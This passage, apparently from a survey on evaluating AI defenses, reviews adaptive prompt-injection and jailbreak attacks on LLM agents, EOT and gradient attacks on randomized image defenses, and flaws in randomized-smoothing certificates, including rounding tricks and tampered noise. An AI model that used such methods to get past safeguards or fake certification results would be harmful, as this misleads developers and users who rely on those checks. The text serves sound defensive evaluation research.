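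The attackers also learned from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents that kept a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios left 5% of scenarios unbroken after 150 queries, compared with 35% for agents that began every scenario with no stored strategies. A bound calculated from the first 20 scenarios would therefore not hold for the last 20.

Web agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, did worse. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites and tested up to 11 defenses for two kinds of agent, both running on a small Qwen model. With up to ten rounds to revise each page, the attacker achieved its goal in about 92% of runs, averaged over the defenses.

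Adaptation explains less of that figure than it seems to. Without any defense, the original pages worked in 89% of runs on one kind of agent and 92% on the other, and most defenses barely lowered those rates. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defense had appeared to help. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots for signs of manipulation, held the success rate to 16% on one agent and 24% on the other. Revised pages raised these rates to 81% and 78%. For other defenses, changing the static set of attacks mattered as much as adaptation. Two versions of a detector called WARD stopped every attack from an older benchmark with openly malicious pop-ups, but attacks using the new pages succeeded in at least 87% of runs, even before any revision.

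Not every defense collapses under adaptive testing. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to ignore injections. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, kept its model close to the undefended original during training, even on text containing an attack, where the original behaves badly. SecPO compares the model to the original's behavior on the same text without the attack. It also trains on strong attacks, each built with up to 240 tries, instead of fixed templates.

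With 800 attempts per scenario, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo scenarios against this model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. If the test used the same 80 scenarios as Nasr and colleagues, 8.8% is 7 successes, and the upper bound on the success rate for similar scenarios is about 16%. Chen and colleagues trained on one attack method and tested on three others, the most successful of which reached 13.3%. One member of the team had built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, so the testers knew how to use it. This is a large improvement against these attackers, but outsiders may find attacks the team missed.

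### Does only the strongest attacker count?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works and has ample computing power, so that a test measures the defense and not the attacker's limits. On this view, a defense that a rented cluster of chips can break in 24 hours offers no real security, even if most attackers would not bother. The argument is also supported by evidence that later attackers can reuse a successful attack without repeating the search. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had fooled the Qwen agents and, without revising them further, showed them to agents running on two other models. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time under every defense.

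The opposing view is that attackers have limited time, money and access. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) object in *Helpful to a Fault* that a plain success rate ignores the resources an attack used. Monitoring increases the resources needed. The campaign that needed 277 rounds sent up to 2,770 messages, and if each failed message carried a 0.1% chance of a ban, the attacker would have had about a 6% chance of getting that far on one account. Attackers may also know little about the defense. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defense and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

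The disagreement depends largely on whether an attacker can reuse a successful attack. If one prompt works against everyone, the difficulty of finding it protects only the first victim, and the developer should plan for the strongest attacker likely to try. The effort does provide protection if an attacker must search again for each target while being monitored. In either case, a test measures only the attackers who took part. Even the demanding tests by Nasr and colleagues stopped at 800 queries, so a report on such a test should give the query limit along with the success rate.

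### Time to the first break

The simplest way to include the budget is to plot ASR@k against k. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports ASR@k for an automated attack on 50 harmful goals. With ten attempts per goal, the attack achieved all 50 goals against Qwen3-8B and 96% of them against Llama 3.1 70B. Doubling the budget added little.

The curve is harder to estimate when some scenarios don't break during the test. A scenario that survives 800 queries might break on the 801st or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the tester knows only that the first break would take more than 800 queries. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

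Leaving out the unbroken scenarios can reverse a comparison between defenses. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries to the first success, counting only scenarios in which the search succeeded. This median is 73.5 for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting and 110 with MELON, so MELON looks harder to break. But the search broke 71% of scenarios with MELON and 47% with Spotlighting. When every scenario is counted, the median with Spotlighting is more than 800 queries, because the search failed in over half of them.

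The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the unbroken runs correctly, including runs that ended early. Each time a break occurs, the tester divides the number of breaks, d, by the number of scenarios still under attack, n. The estimated share still unbroken at time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all break times up to t

Suppose a tester attacks ten scenarios. One breaks at query 50, which leaves 90% unbroken. Two runs crash at query 80, so seven remain. One of these breaks at query 100, which lowers the estimated unbroken share to 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. Two more break at query 200, which lowers it to 0.77 × 4/6, or 51%. The attacker's estimated success rate is 49%. Counting the crashed runs as successful defenses would give 40%. If every unbroken run lasts to the same limit, the estimator gives the same curve as simple counting.

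The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the attack was to success. A tester who abandons scenarios that look hopeless for the attacker will overestimate how often the attack would have succeeded.

Talokar and colleagues applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents that use tools. Their program tried up to ten plans for each of 176 harmful requests and recorded which plan first succeeded. They summarize the results by adding up the share of requests broken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. If half of the requests break on the first plan and the rest never do, the sum is 5. If the same half break only on the tenth plan, the sum is 0.5. The success rate after ten plans is 50% in both cases.

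They also estimated hazard ratios, which compare two conditions by the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. For Qwen3-Next, this chance was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as high with requests in Telugu as with requests in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was between 1.18 and 2.08 times as high in Urdu as in English. The same approach could compare a model with and without a defense while adjusting for the difficulty of each request. The error bars on the curves are probably too narrow because they assume independent requests, whereas the 176 requests are four wordings each of 44 tasks.

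A survival curve describes only the attempts made. Extending it past the budget requires an assumption about the remaining scenarios, and that assumption is hard to defend when an attacker may suddenly find a new idea.

### Fresh attackers for the final test

Developers can overfit a defense to the attacks they use while building it. Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD detector on their own attack pages, and the success rate of those attacks fell from about 90% to zero. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups with one kind of agent and 77% with the other, up from 1%. The attack success rate was measured on the original pages, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would stop an attacker who revises pages to evade it. For the final measurement, developers need separate attacks, from methods or people not involved in development. Once they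 change the defense in response to the results, those attacks become part of development too.

Testers also need to rerun the attacks that succeeded. Suppose a search produces 100 candidate prompts that each work 10% of the time, and the tester tries each one five times. There is a 58% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times, and so appear to work at least 60% of the time. Fresh runs of the chosen prompt give an unbiased estimate of its true rate. Zhang and colleagues ran every page that their search selected three more times.

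To draw conclusions about attackers in general, a tester can treat the attackers themselves as the sample. If 59 independently recruited teams each get a week and all fail, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 5%. A better attacker may still arrive later. If skill varies and attackers come in random order, the chance that the next one is better than all n before is 1/(n + 1). After 500 participants, that chance is one in 501, but there is an even chance that the next 500 will include someone better than anyone so far.

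Both calculations assume that future attackers resemble past ones. Automated attackers improve with each new model. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon succeeded where three Flash models had failed. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests when a stronger attacking model appears.

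## Does adding randomness to a defense make it stronger?

Some developers try to stop adaptive attackers by randomly altering the input or the model on every call, so the attacker has no fixed target. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) proposed this for spam and intrusion filters, because spammers guess which features a filter looks for and then avoid them.

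Most of the evidence comes from programs that label images. A defense can resize each image by a random amount, add random noise, or switch off random parts of the network. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of changes, such as swirling, zooming and compression, in random order. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model used in many image generators. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. For language models, a defense can change random characters in several copies of a prompt and follow the majority of the answers.

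Randomness can lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a jailbreak depends on an odd string of 20 characters and fails if any of them changes. If the defense has a 10% chance of changing each character, the string has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving intact. A jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as an invented excuse, would still work with a few typos, so its chance of success would fall much less.

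Randomness also makes the attacker's feedback noisy. When a new version of an attack does better than the old one, the attacker can't tell whether the change helped or the random draw was lucky.

### Averaging over the randomness

The strongest attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A random defense produces a different gradient on each call. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is an attack technique that averages these gradients. If x is the image, tⱼ(x) is the image after the j-th random alteration, and L is the classifier's error, the attacker follows

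average gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ ∇L(tⱼ(x)), over m random draws

and takes new draws at every step. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random choices, but not which choice it will make next.

Suppose a defense has two equally likely settings, and the attacker can adjust an image in three ways. The adjustments change the classifier's error by +5, −5 and +1 under one setting, and by −5, +5 and +1 under the other. An attacker who looks at only one draw will choose one of the first two adjustments, which lowers the error half the time. An attacker who uses EOT averages over both settings, gets 0, 0 and +1, and chooses the third adjustment, which raises the error under both. A tester who skips the averaging may never find this adjustment and may report robustness that the defense does not have.

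The same idea works without gradients. An attacker can try each candidate prompt under several random edits and keep the prompt with the best average result.

### Re-tests of random defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference whose developers had claimed they would hold even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or otherwise unusable, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses trained the classifier on attacked images, and their claims held up.

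At least three of the seven defenses included random steps. One resized and padded each image at random. Its developers tuned their strongest attack to a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the classifier still labeled 32.8% of images correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT cut the accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image in all ten trials. Another defense switches off random neurons, and its original test used a single step along a single gradient. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps cut its accuracy to 0% as well.

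Attackers may not need EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on five random defenses without averaging, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing, 200 gradient calculations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the EOT attack. The example with three adjustments shows why this can work. Over many small steps, the +5 and −5 changes cancel out while the +1 changes add up. EOT improved the attack only against defenses with a lot of randomness.

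Adding more randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so developers retrain it on randomly altered ones. The classifier then learns to ignore the alterations, so they offer less protection. Gao and colleagues proved this for a simple case with two classes of numbers, scattered around +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The defense adds noise with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift each number by 0.5.

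| Version | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows the measure that Gao and colleagues use. It rises when the defense adds noise, even though the classifier gets fewer numbers right under attack. The noise causes many errors before the attack begins, and the measure leaves those out. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy and remove the apparent gain. On real images, retraining likewise made BaRT nearly useless.

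Averaging gradients does not always expose a weak defense. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. BaRT's developers had estimated gradients with small neural networks that imitate each transformation. An attack of that kind left 52.3% of images correctly labeled, while one that used exact gradients wherever they exist left 25.2%.

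Sitawarin and colleagues then used an automatic search to build the strongest random defense they could. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 70.8% under standard EOT but 6.3% under their own attack, which uses a different measure of error and momentum from earlier steps, among other changes, and is less affected by noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the new attack. A test that is nearly right on one set of images can therefore be badly wrong on another. Non-random classifiers trained on attacked images did better on both sets, with 33% to 37% on Imagenette and 45% to 47% on CIFAR-10.

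### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defense, and reported that a classifier protected by it labeled about 71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory, so its developers approximated the gradient numerically.

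In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients directly through a shortened version of the process instead of approximating them. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the old approximation to 46.8%. Both attacks used EOT, so the mistake was in the gradients, not the averaging. For GDMP, a similar defense, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure in a separate test.

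Purification also looks stronger when the attack doesn't average over random draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 69.0% for DiffPure when the attack used one draw per step and 56.0% when it averaged ten.

More recent work asks how much protection would remain if the attacker knew the random draws. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this by using the same fixed draws in the attack and in the final check:

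| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attacker knows the draws | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Yuezhang and Wei regard the last row as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients. EOT looks for a change that works on average across random draws, but the defense uses a single draw, and the best change for that draw may be quite different. However, the last row applies to an attacker who can learn or predict the draws, for example from a leaked random seed. An attacker who can't do this has to aim for the average. Against that attacker, the true figure is below 59.3% if a better attack exists, but it may still be above 23.7%.

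Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification does not bring an attacked image back to the original. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average distance between them from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's changes and rarely reverse them.

An experiment in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these results. When DiffPure used the same starting noise on every call, its accuracy under attack fell only from 88% to 67%. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from the noise removal, not the randomness. But they fixed only the starting noise, and Liu and colleagues found that a similar defense kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the random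 draws made during noise removal. Lucas and colleagues also used an attack from AutoAttack, a standard suite that Lee and Kim found weaker than EOT against purification. The 67% is therefore probably too high.

Good tests of these defenses take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion defense that used about 2,000 hours of chip time and produced useless gradients. A later attack succeeded after two days on two high-end chips. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion defenses, but still uses it, with full gradients, to allow comparison with other methods. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's advice and averages over 20 draws.

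### Retries against a random defense

A defense with an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt will more likely than not fail within 69 attempts, because the chance that it stops all 69 is 0.99⁶⁹, or just under 50%.

An attacker can get past a randomized defense by trying the same input repeatedly, without improving it. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Repetition doesn't work against a defense without randomness, because it gives the same answer to the same input every time.

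Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that many tests of diffusion defenses ran each final image through the defense only once, which understates the danger from attackers who resubmit an image. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and counted an image as broken if any of several purifications failed. Accuracy dropped below 17.19%. This figure is not comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%, which was measured with only one try per image.

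Voting makes retries less useful. If each draw has a 1% chance of failing and the defense takes the majority of five independent draws, it fails about once in 100,000 tries. An attacker would then need about 70,000 tries for even odds. But if the attacker finds an input that fools 80% of draws, voting raises the success rate to 94%. As the number of votes grows, the defense becomes almost deterministic, and the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to find an input that fools most draws. Kassis and colleagues found that voting partly protected diffusion purification, then defeated the combined defense with smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels.

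*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging a random defense by its average output and counting an attack as successful only if it changes that average. This test is fair to a defense that averages many draws in actual use, but it misses attacks that succeed only some of the time against a defense that makes a single draw per request.

### When randomness helps

Game theory offers the clearest argument for randomness. Suppose a developer has two filters, and each of two attacks beats one of them. If the attacker knows which filter is in use, the right attack always succeeds. If the developer picks a filter at random each time, either attack succeeds half the time. Game theorists call such a random choice a mixed strategy. If the developer uses defense d with probability q(d), and attack a beats it with probability p(a, d), the attacker's best chance on one attempt is

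the largest value, over all attacks a, of Σ q(d) × p(a, d)

The developer chooses the probabilities q(d) that make this value as small as possible. The best mixture is never worse than the best single defense, because the developer could give that defense a probability of 1.

The advantage disappears if one attack works against most of the options. If a third attack beats each filter 70% of the time, it still succeeds 70% of the time when the defense mixes them. Attackers can use EOT to search for such an attack. Random resizing probably failed because an image gives a classifier much the same information at every size, so one attack works at all of them. Mixing helps when the options have different weaknesses, and Gao and colleagues suggest building defenses from parts chosen so that an attack on one does not affect the others. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness added without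 such a principle rarely helps.

The argument also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt, or that each failure is costly. A developer can try to limit the damage from retries by keeping the random choice secret and fixed for each user. Suppose there are 100 equally likely filters and each attack beats exactly one. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 69 tries:

| How the developer chooses the filter | Attacker repeats one attack | Attacker tries 69 different attacks |
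|---|---|---|
| At random on each call | 50% | 50% |
| Once per user, kept secret | 1% | 69% |

Fixing the filter for each user defeats simple repetition, but it helps an attacker who tries different attacks, because each failure rules out one filter. Once an attack works, it also keeps working on that user. The defense could instead calculate the choice from the input and a secret key. The same input then always goes through the same filter, but an attacker may get another random choice by changing one character.

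Secretly choosing a defense for each user is most useful when an attacker targets many people at once. If 10,000 AI agents with secretly chosen filters read the same malicious web page, an injection that beats one filter in 100 will hijack about 100 of them. If all the agents used the same filter, an attacker who knew which one could hijack all 10,000.

Developers can also hide a single processing step from everyone. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes this for image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes encrypting each file with a secret key before the detector reads it, because attackers can often guess ordinary processing steps. These defenses depend on the attacker being unable to steal the key or learn enough about the hidden step from the system's answers to get around it.

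Noisy feedback also forces an attacker who can only send queries to send more of them. Suppose the attacker sees a score for each attempt, and the random variation in that score is ten times as large as the improvement from a good change. To pick the better of two versions 95% of the time, the attacker must try each about 540 times. Without the noise, one try each would be enough. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that random changes to the input can also make a classifier misclassify harmless inputs, while a defense that alters only the reported score leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged.

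Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries. The attacker needs extra queries to average out the randomness, which matters most when each query risks a ban. The protection is much weaker if the attacker has a copy of the system, or can work out its random steps and imitate them, because averaging on a private copy takes only computing time. The randomness also hinders honest testers, so Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers who use a random defense also test a version without it.

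## When can a random defense be proved robust?

Many random defenses for image classifiers turned out much weaker than their developers had reported. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, has a theorem that covers every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Other researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for the method. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact limit of what the method can guarantee and used it to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that no other certified defense could handle at the time.

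### From noisy copies to a guaranteed radius

To certify the label of one image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and see which label the classifier gives most often.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The usual choice is a Clopper-Pearson bound with an error probability of 0.001.
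4. If p is above one half, report the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label may have been the most common among the original 100 partly by luck. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 50% and 1.28 for p = 90%.

The smoothed classifier gives each image the label that its noisy copies are most likely to get. The theorem guarantees that this label stays the same for every image less than R away from the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels each.

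If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound solves p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, and extra copies raise the limit slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
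| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the content of the image. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labeled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack and could certify 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, the figures were 44% correct without an attack and 12% certified at a radius of 3. The classifier must also train on noisy images, or it will label the noisy copies poorly.

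### Why the theorem holds

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by a distance d. The noisy copies of the picture then shift by the same distance. The tester knows only that the classifier labeled a share p of the original noisy copies "cat", and must allow for the worst classifier consistent with that result.

That classifier would give wrong answers where the ratio of noisy copies after the attack to noisy copies before it is highest. With Gaussian noise, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of the attack and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack and gives a wrong answer everywhere beyond it. The argument resembles the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which gives the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

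The boundary lies at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the attack, the probability of "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With p = 90% and σ = 1, an attack of size 1.0 lowers the probability to 61% at worst, and one of size 1.28 lowers it to 50%.

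The argument makes no assumptions about the network, so the method works for networks of any size or design. A tester who knows only p and σ can't certify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier would fail just beyond it. Real networks usually resist changes somewhat larger than the certified radius.

### What remains a matter of chance

The theorem is exact, but p comes from sampling. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of using a bound that is too high. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs, so the chance of at least one such error was up to 39%. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would produce up to ten such errors on average.

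Dividing the permitted error probability by the number of images lets all the certificates hold together at the chosen confidence. For 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Even if a bound is too high, the radius may still be correct, because most classifiers do better than the worst case.

Sampling gives a guarantee against an attacker here because the defender controls the noise. An attacker can choose the image but not the random draws, so the tester can sample from the same noise distribution the defense will use.

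The theorem describes an ideal classifier that uses the exact probability of every label. A working system has to take a vote among a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' voting procedure abstains unless one label is far enough ahead to keep the chance of returning a label that differs from the ideal classifier's at or below 0.1%. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

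An attacker may be able to bring the vote close to a tie with a change just inside the certified radius, so that the system abstains most of the time. The certificate protects against wrong labels but not against these abstentions. The attacker can also resubmit the image to get a new vote, and each vote has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong label.

### Stopping early

Certifying an image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on one graphics chip. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) points out two problems with fixing the number of copies in advance. Ten copies may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified, which wastes the other 99,990. Or 100,000 copies may be too few to decide, and the tester cannot add more because the first test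 has used up the permitted error.

A confidence sequence solves both problems because it stays valid however often the tester checks the results. In Voráček's test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it took an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was certifiable at a radius of 0.5. An earlier method took 1,976, because it tried up to four fixed sample sizes in turn and divided the permitted error equally among them. At a radius of 2, the confidence sequence took an average of 2,130 copies and the earlier method took 4,623.

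So few copies are enough because a small radius does not require a high p. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 needs p above 69%, which a fixed-size test can establish with 19 copies if all get the same label. Images close to the threshold need many more copies, which raises the average. Stopping early doesn't help much with the largest radii, since a radius of 3.8σ still takes almost 100,000 copies even if all get the same label.

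### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for misclassified images just inside the certified radius. They began with methods that use no sampling, where no such images should exist. For simple linear classifiers with random weights, they found them about half the time when ordinary software measured the size of the change, and about 5% of the time when they also allowed for rounding in that measurement. For a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, a standard verification program wrongly certified about 16% of the images they attacked.

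Many of these violations were tiny. One image of a digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the change that fooled the classifier measured 333.6087764918924. An attacker gains almost nothing from such a gap, but Jin and colleagues also constructed a case with a rounding error of about 1,000. They propose calculating with intervals that always contain the exact value, which reduced the success rate of their attack on the random linear classifiers to zero.

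Their results for randomized smoothing are less convincing. The attack succeeded on up to 21% of images certified with 100 copies and up to 4.8% of those certified with 10,000. Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce this in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* and suggest it may be due to chance. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and apparently counted a version as a success if it won a bare majority in one vote, so some would win by luck. The lower success rate with more copies fits this explanation. The highest rates also came with noise seven times as large as the whole range of pixel values, which leaves little of the image to recognize.

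Voráček and Hein demonstrated a serious flaw with classifiers they built to exploit it. When a computer adds noise to a pixel, rounding discards the lowest digits, and the result can carry traces of the original value. A classifier can use these traces to recognize noisy copies of one image and always give them the same label. The image then gets a large certified radius, even if copies of a nearly identical image get a different label. One of their classifiers received a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although changes of size 1 or less fooled it on every image.

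A dishonest company could use this trick to pass an official test if it knew the test images. To prevent this, Voráček and Hein draw each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole brightness levels, with probabilities calculated to high precision. If the tester reuses the same noise for every image, this takes 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82. For ordinary classifiers, the new certificates were almost the same as the old ones, so rounding has probably not caused honest developers to report false radii.

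The proof also requires that the classifier's answers do not depend on earlier inputs. This excludes, for example, a classifier mentioned by Voráček and Hein that gives one answer for its first million calls and another afterward.

### Manipulated noise

Someone who controls the source of the noise can falsify a certificate without changing the classifier. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered a common random number generator so that the noise no longer followed a bell curve. In their strongest version, which made all the noise positive, the certified radius grew by more than half for 28% of images and by a factor of 81 for one. That factor is so large because the image's true radius was tiny. No radius could exceed 0.80 with their settings, so the true one must have been below 0.01.

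An overstated radius matters because images that fool the model become common not far beyond the correct radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues in which an attack succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

NIST's standard randomness tests easily detected the strongest manipulation in streams of a million bits. Two milder versions, which still raised the radius by more than half for 7% to 9% of images, also failed some of the tests at that length. However, their pass rates dropped clearly only for streams longer than 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. Certification software should therefore test long samples of the noise itself, since a generator can look acceptable in a short test of its raw bits.

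This attacker needs access to the software, hardware or cloud service that supplies the random numbers. In encryption, the US National Security Agency has already placed a backdoor in a widely used random number generator.

### SmoothLLM and fragile prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority.

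Its guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack, called k-instability, which means that the attack always fails if at least k characters of the added string change. Let a be the probability that the random changes hit at least k of those characters in one copy. As restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the probability that the defense works is

Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)^(N − t), for t from N/2 to N

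which is the chance that the attack fails in at least half of the copies. With a = 80% and ten copies, the defense works 99.4% of the time. An attacker who resubmits the same prompt would still have an even chance of success within 109 tries.

In Gaussian smoothing, the tester measures p for the given image without assuming anything about how the attacker found the change. SmoothLLM's formula instead assumes that the attack is fragile. A developer can use it to calculate how well voting works against fragile attacks, but an attacker can look for a sturdier one.

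Even the attacks that inspired the defense do not quite fit the assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examined GCG, which uses gradients to build a nonsense string, and the rewriting attack PAIR. Their success rates fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some number k of changes. For example, if each changed character cut the success rate by a fifth, an attack that initially always worked would still work 33% of the time after five changes and 11% after ten.

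*Towards Realistic Guarantees* therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. The attack then fails in each copy with probability at least a × (1 − ε). With a = 80% and ten copies, ε = 0.3 lowers the guaranteed success of the defense from 99.4% to 76%, and ε = 0.5 lowers it to 37%. The new assumption is more realistic, but ε is measured on known attacks, so the guarantee covers a new attack only if that attack is at least as fragile as the known ones.

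### Few characters, many meanings

Gaussian smoothing suits images because a small change in pixel values rarely changes what a picture shows. In text, the number of changed characters is a much worse measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one letter turns "do not" into "do now", while a paraphrase may keep the meaning and change nearly every character. A guarantee for up to five changed characters covers a few typing errors or inserted symbols, but not an attacker who retells the request as a story or translates it.

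*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) changes the copies by rewording them while keeping their meaning. In experiments with three models and three attacks, this defense balanced resisting attacks and following ordinary instructions better than the other defenses tested. A proof like the one for images would be difficult because it would require calculating how much the possible rewordings of two prompts overlap. A formula gives the overlap for Gaussian noise, but nobody has one for paraphrases written by a language model.

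### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes erase-and-check, a defense against adversarial prompts that does not need randomness. It deletes tokens from a prompt in many ways and runs a safety filter on every version. If the filter flags any of them, the defense rejects the prompt.

Suppose the filter recognizes a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. One of the versions with tokens deleted is exactly the original request, so the filter will flag it. The proof holds whichever tokens the attacker adds.

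The number of versions of a prompt that the filter must check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter must check 21 versions if up to 20 extra tokens come at the end, and 1,811 if they form one block anywhere. If the attacker can scatter them, it must check 166,751 versions for up to three extra tokens and more than 10²⁰ for up to 20.

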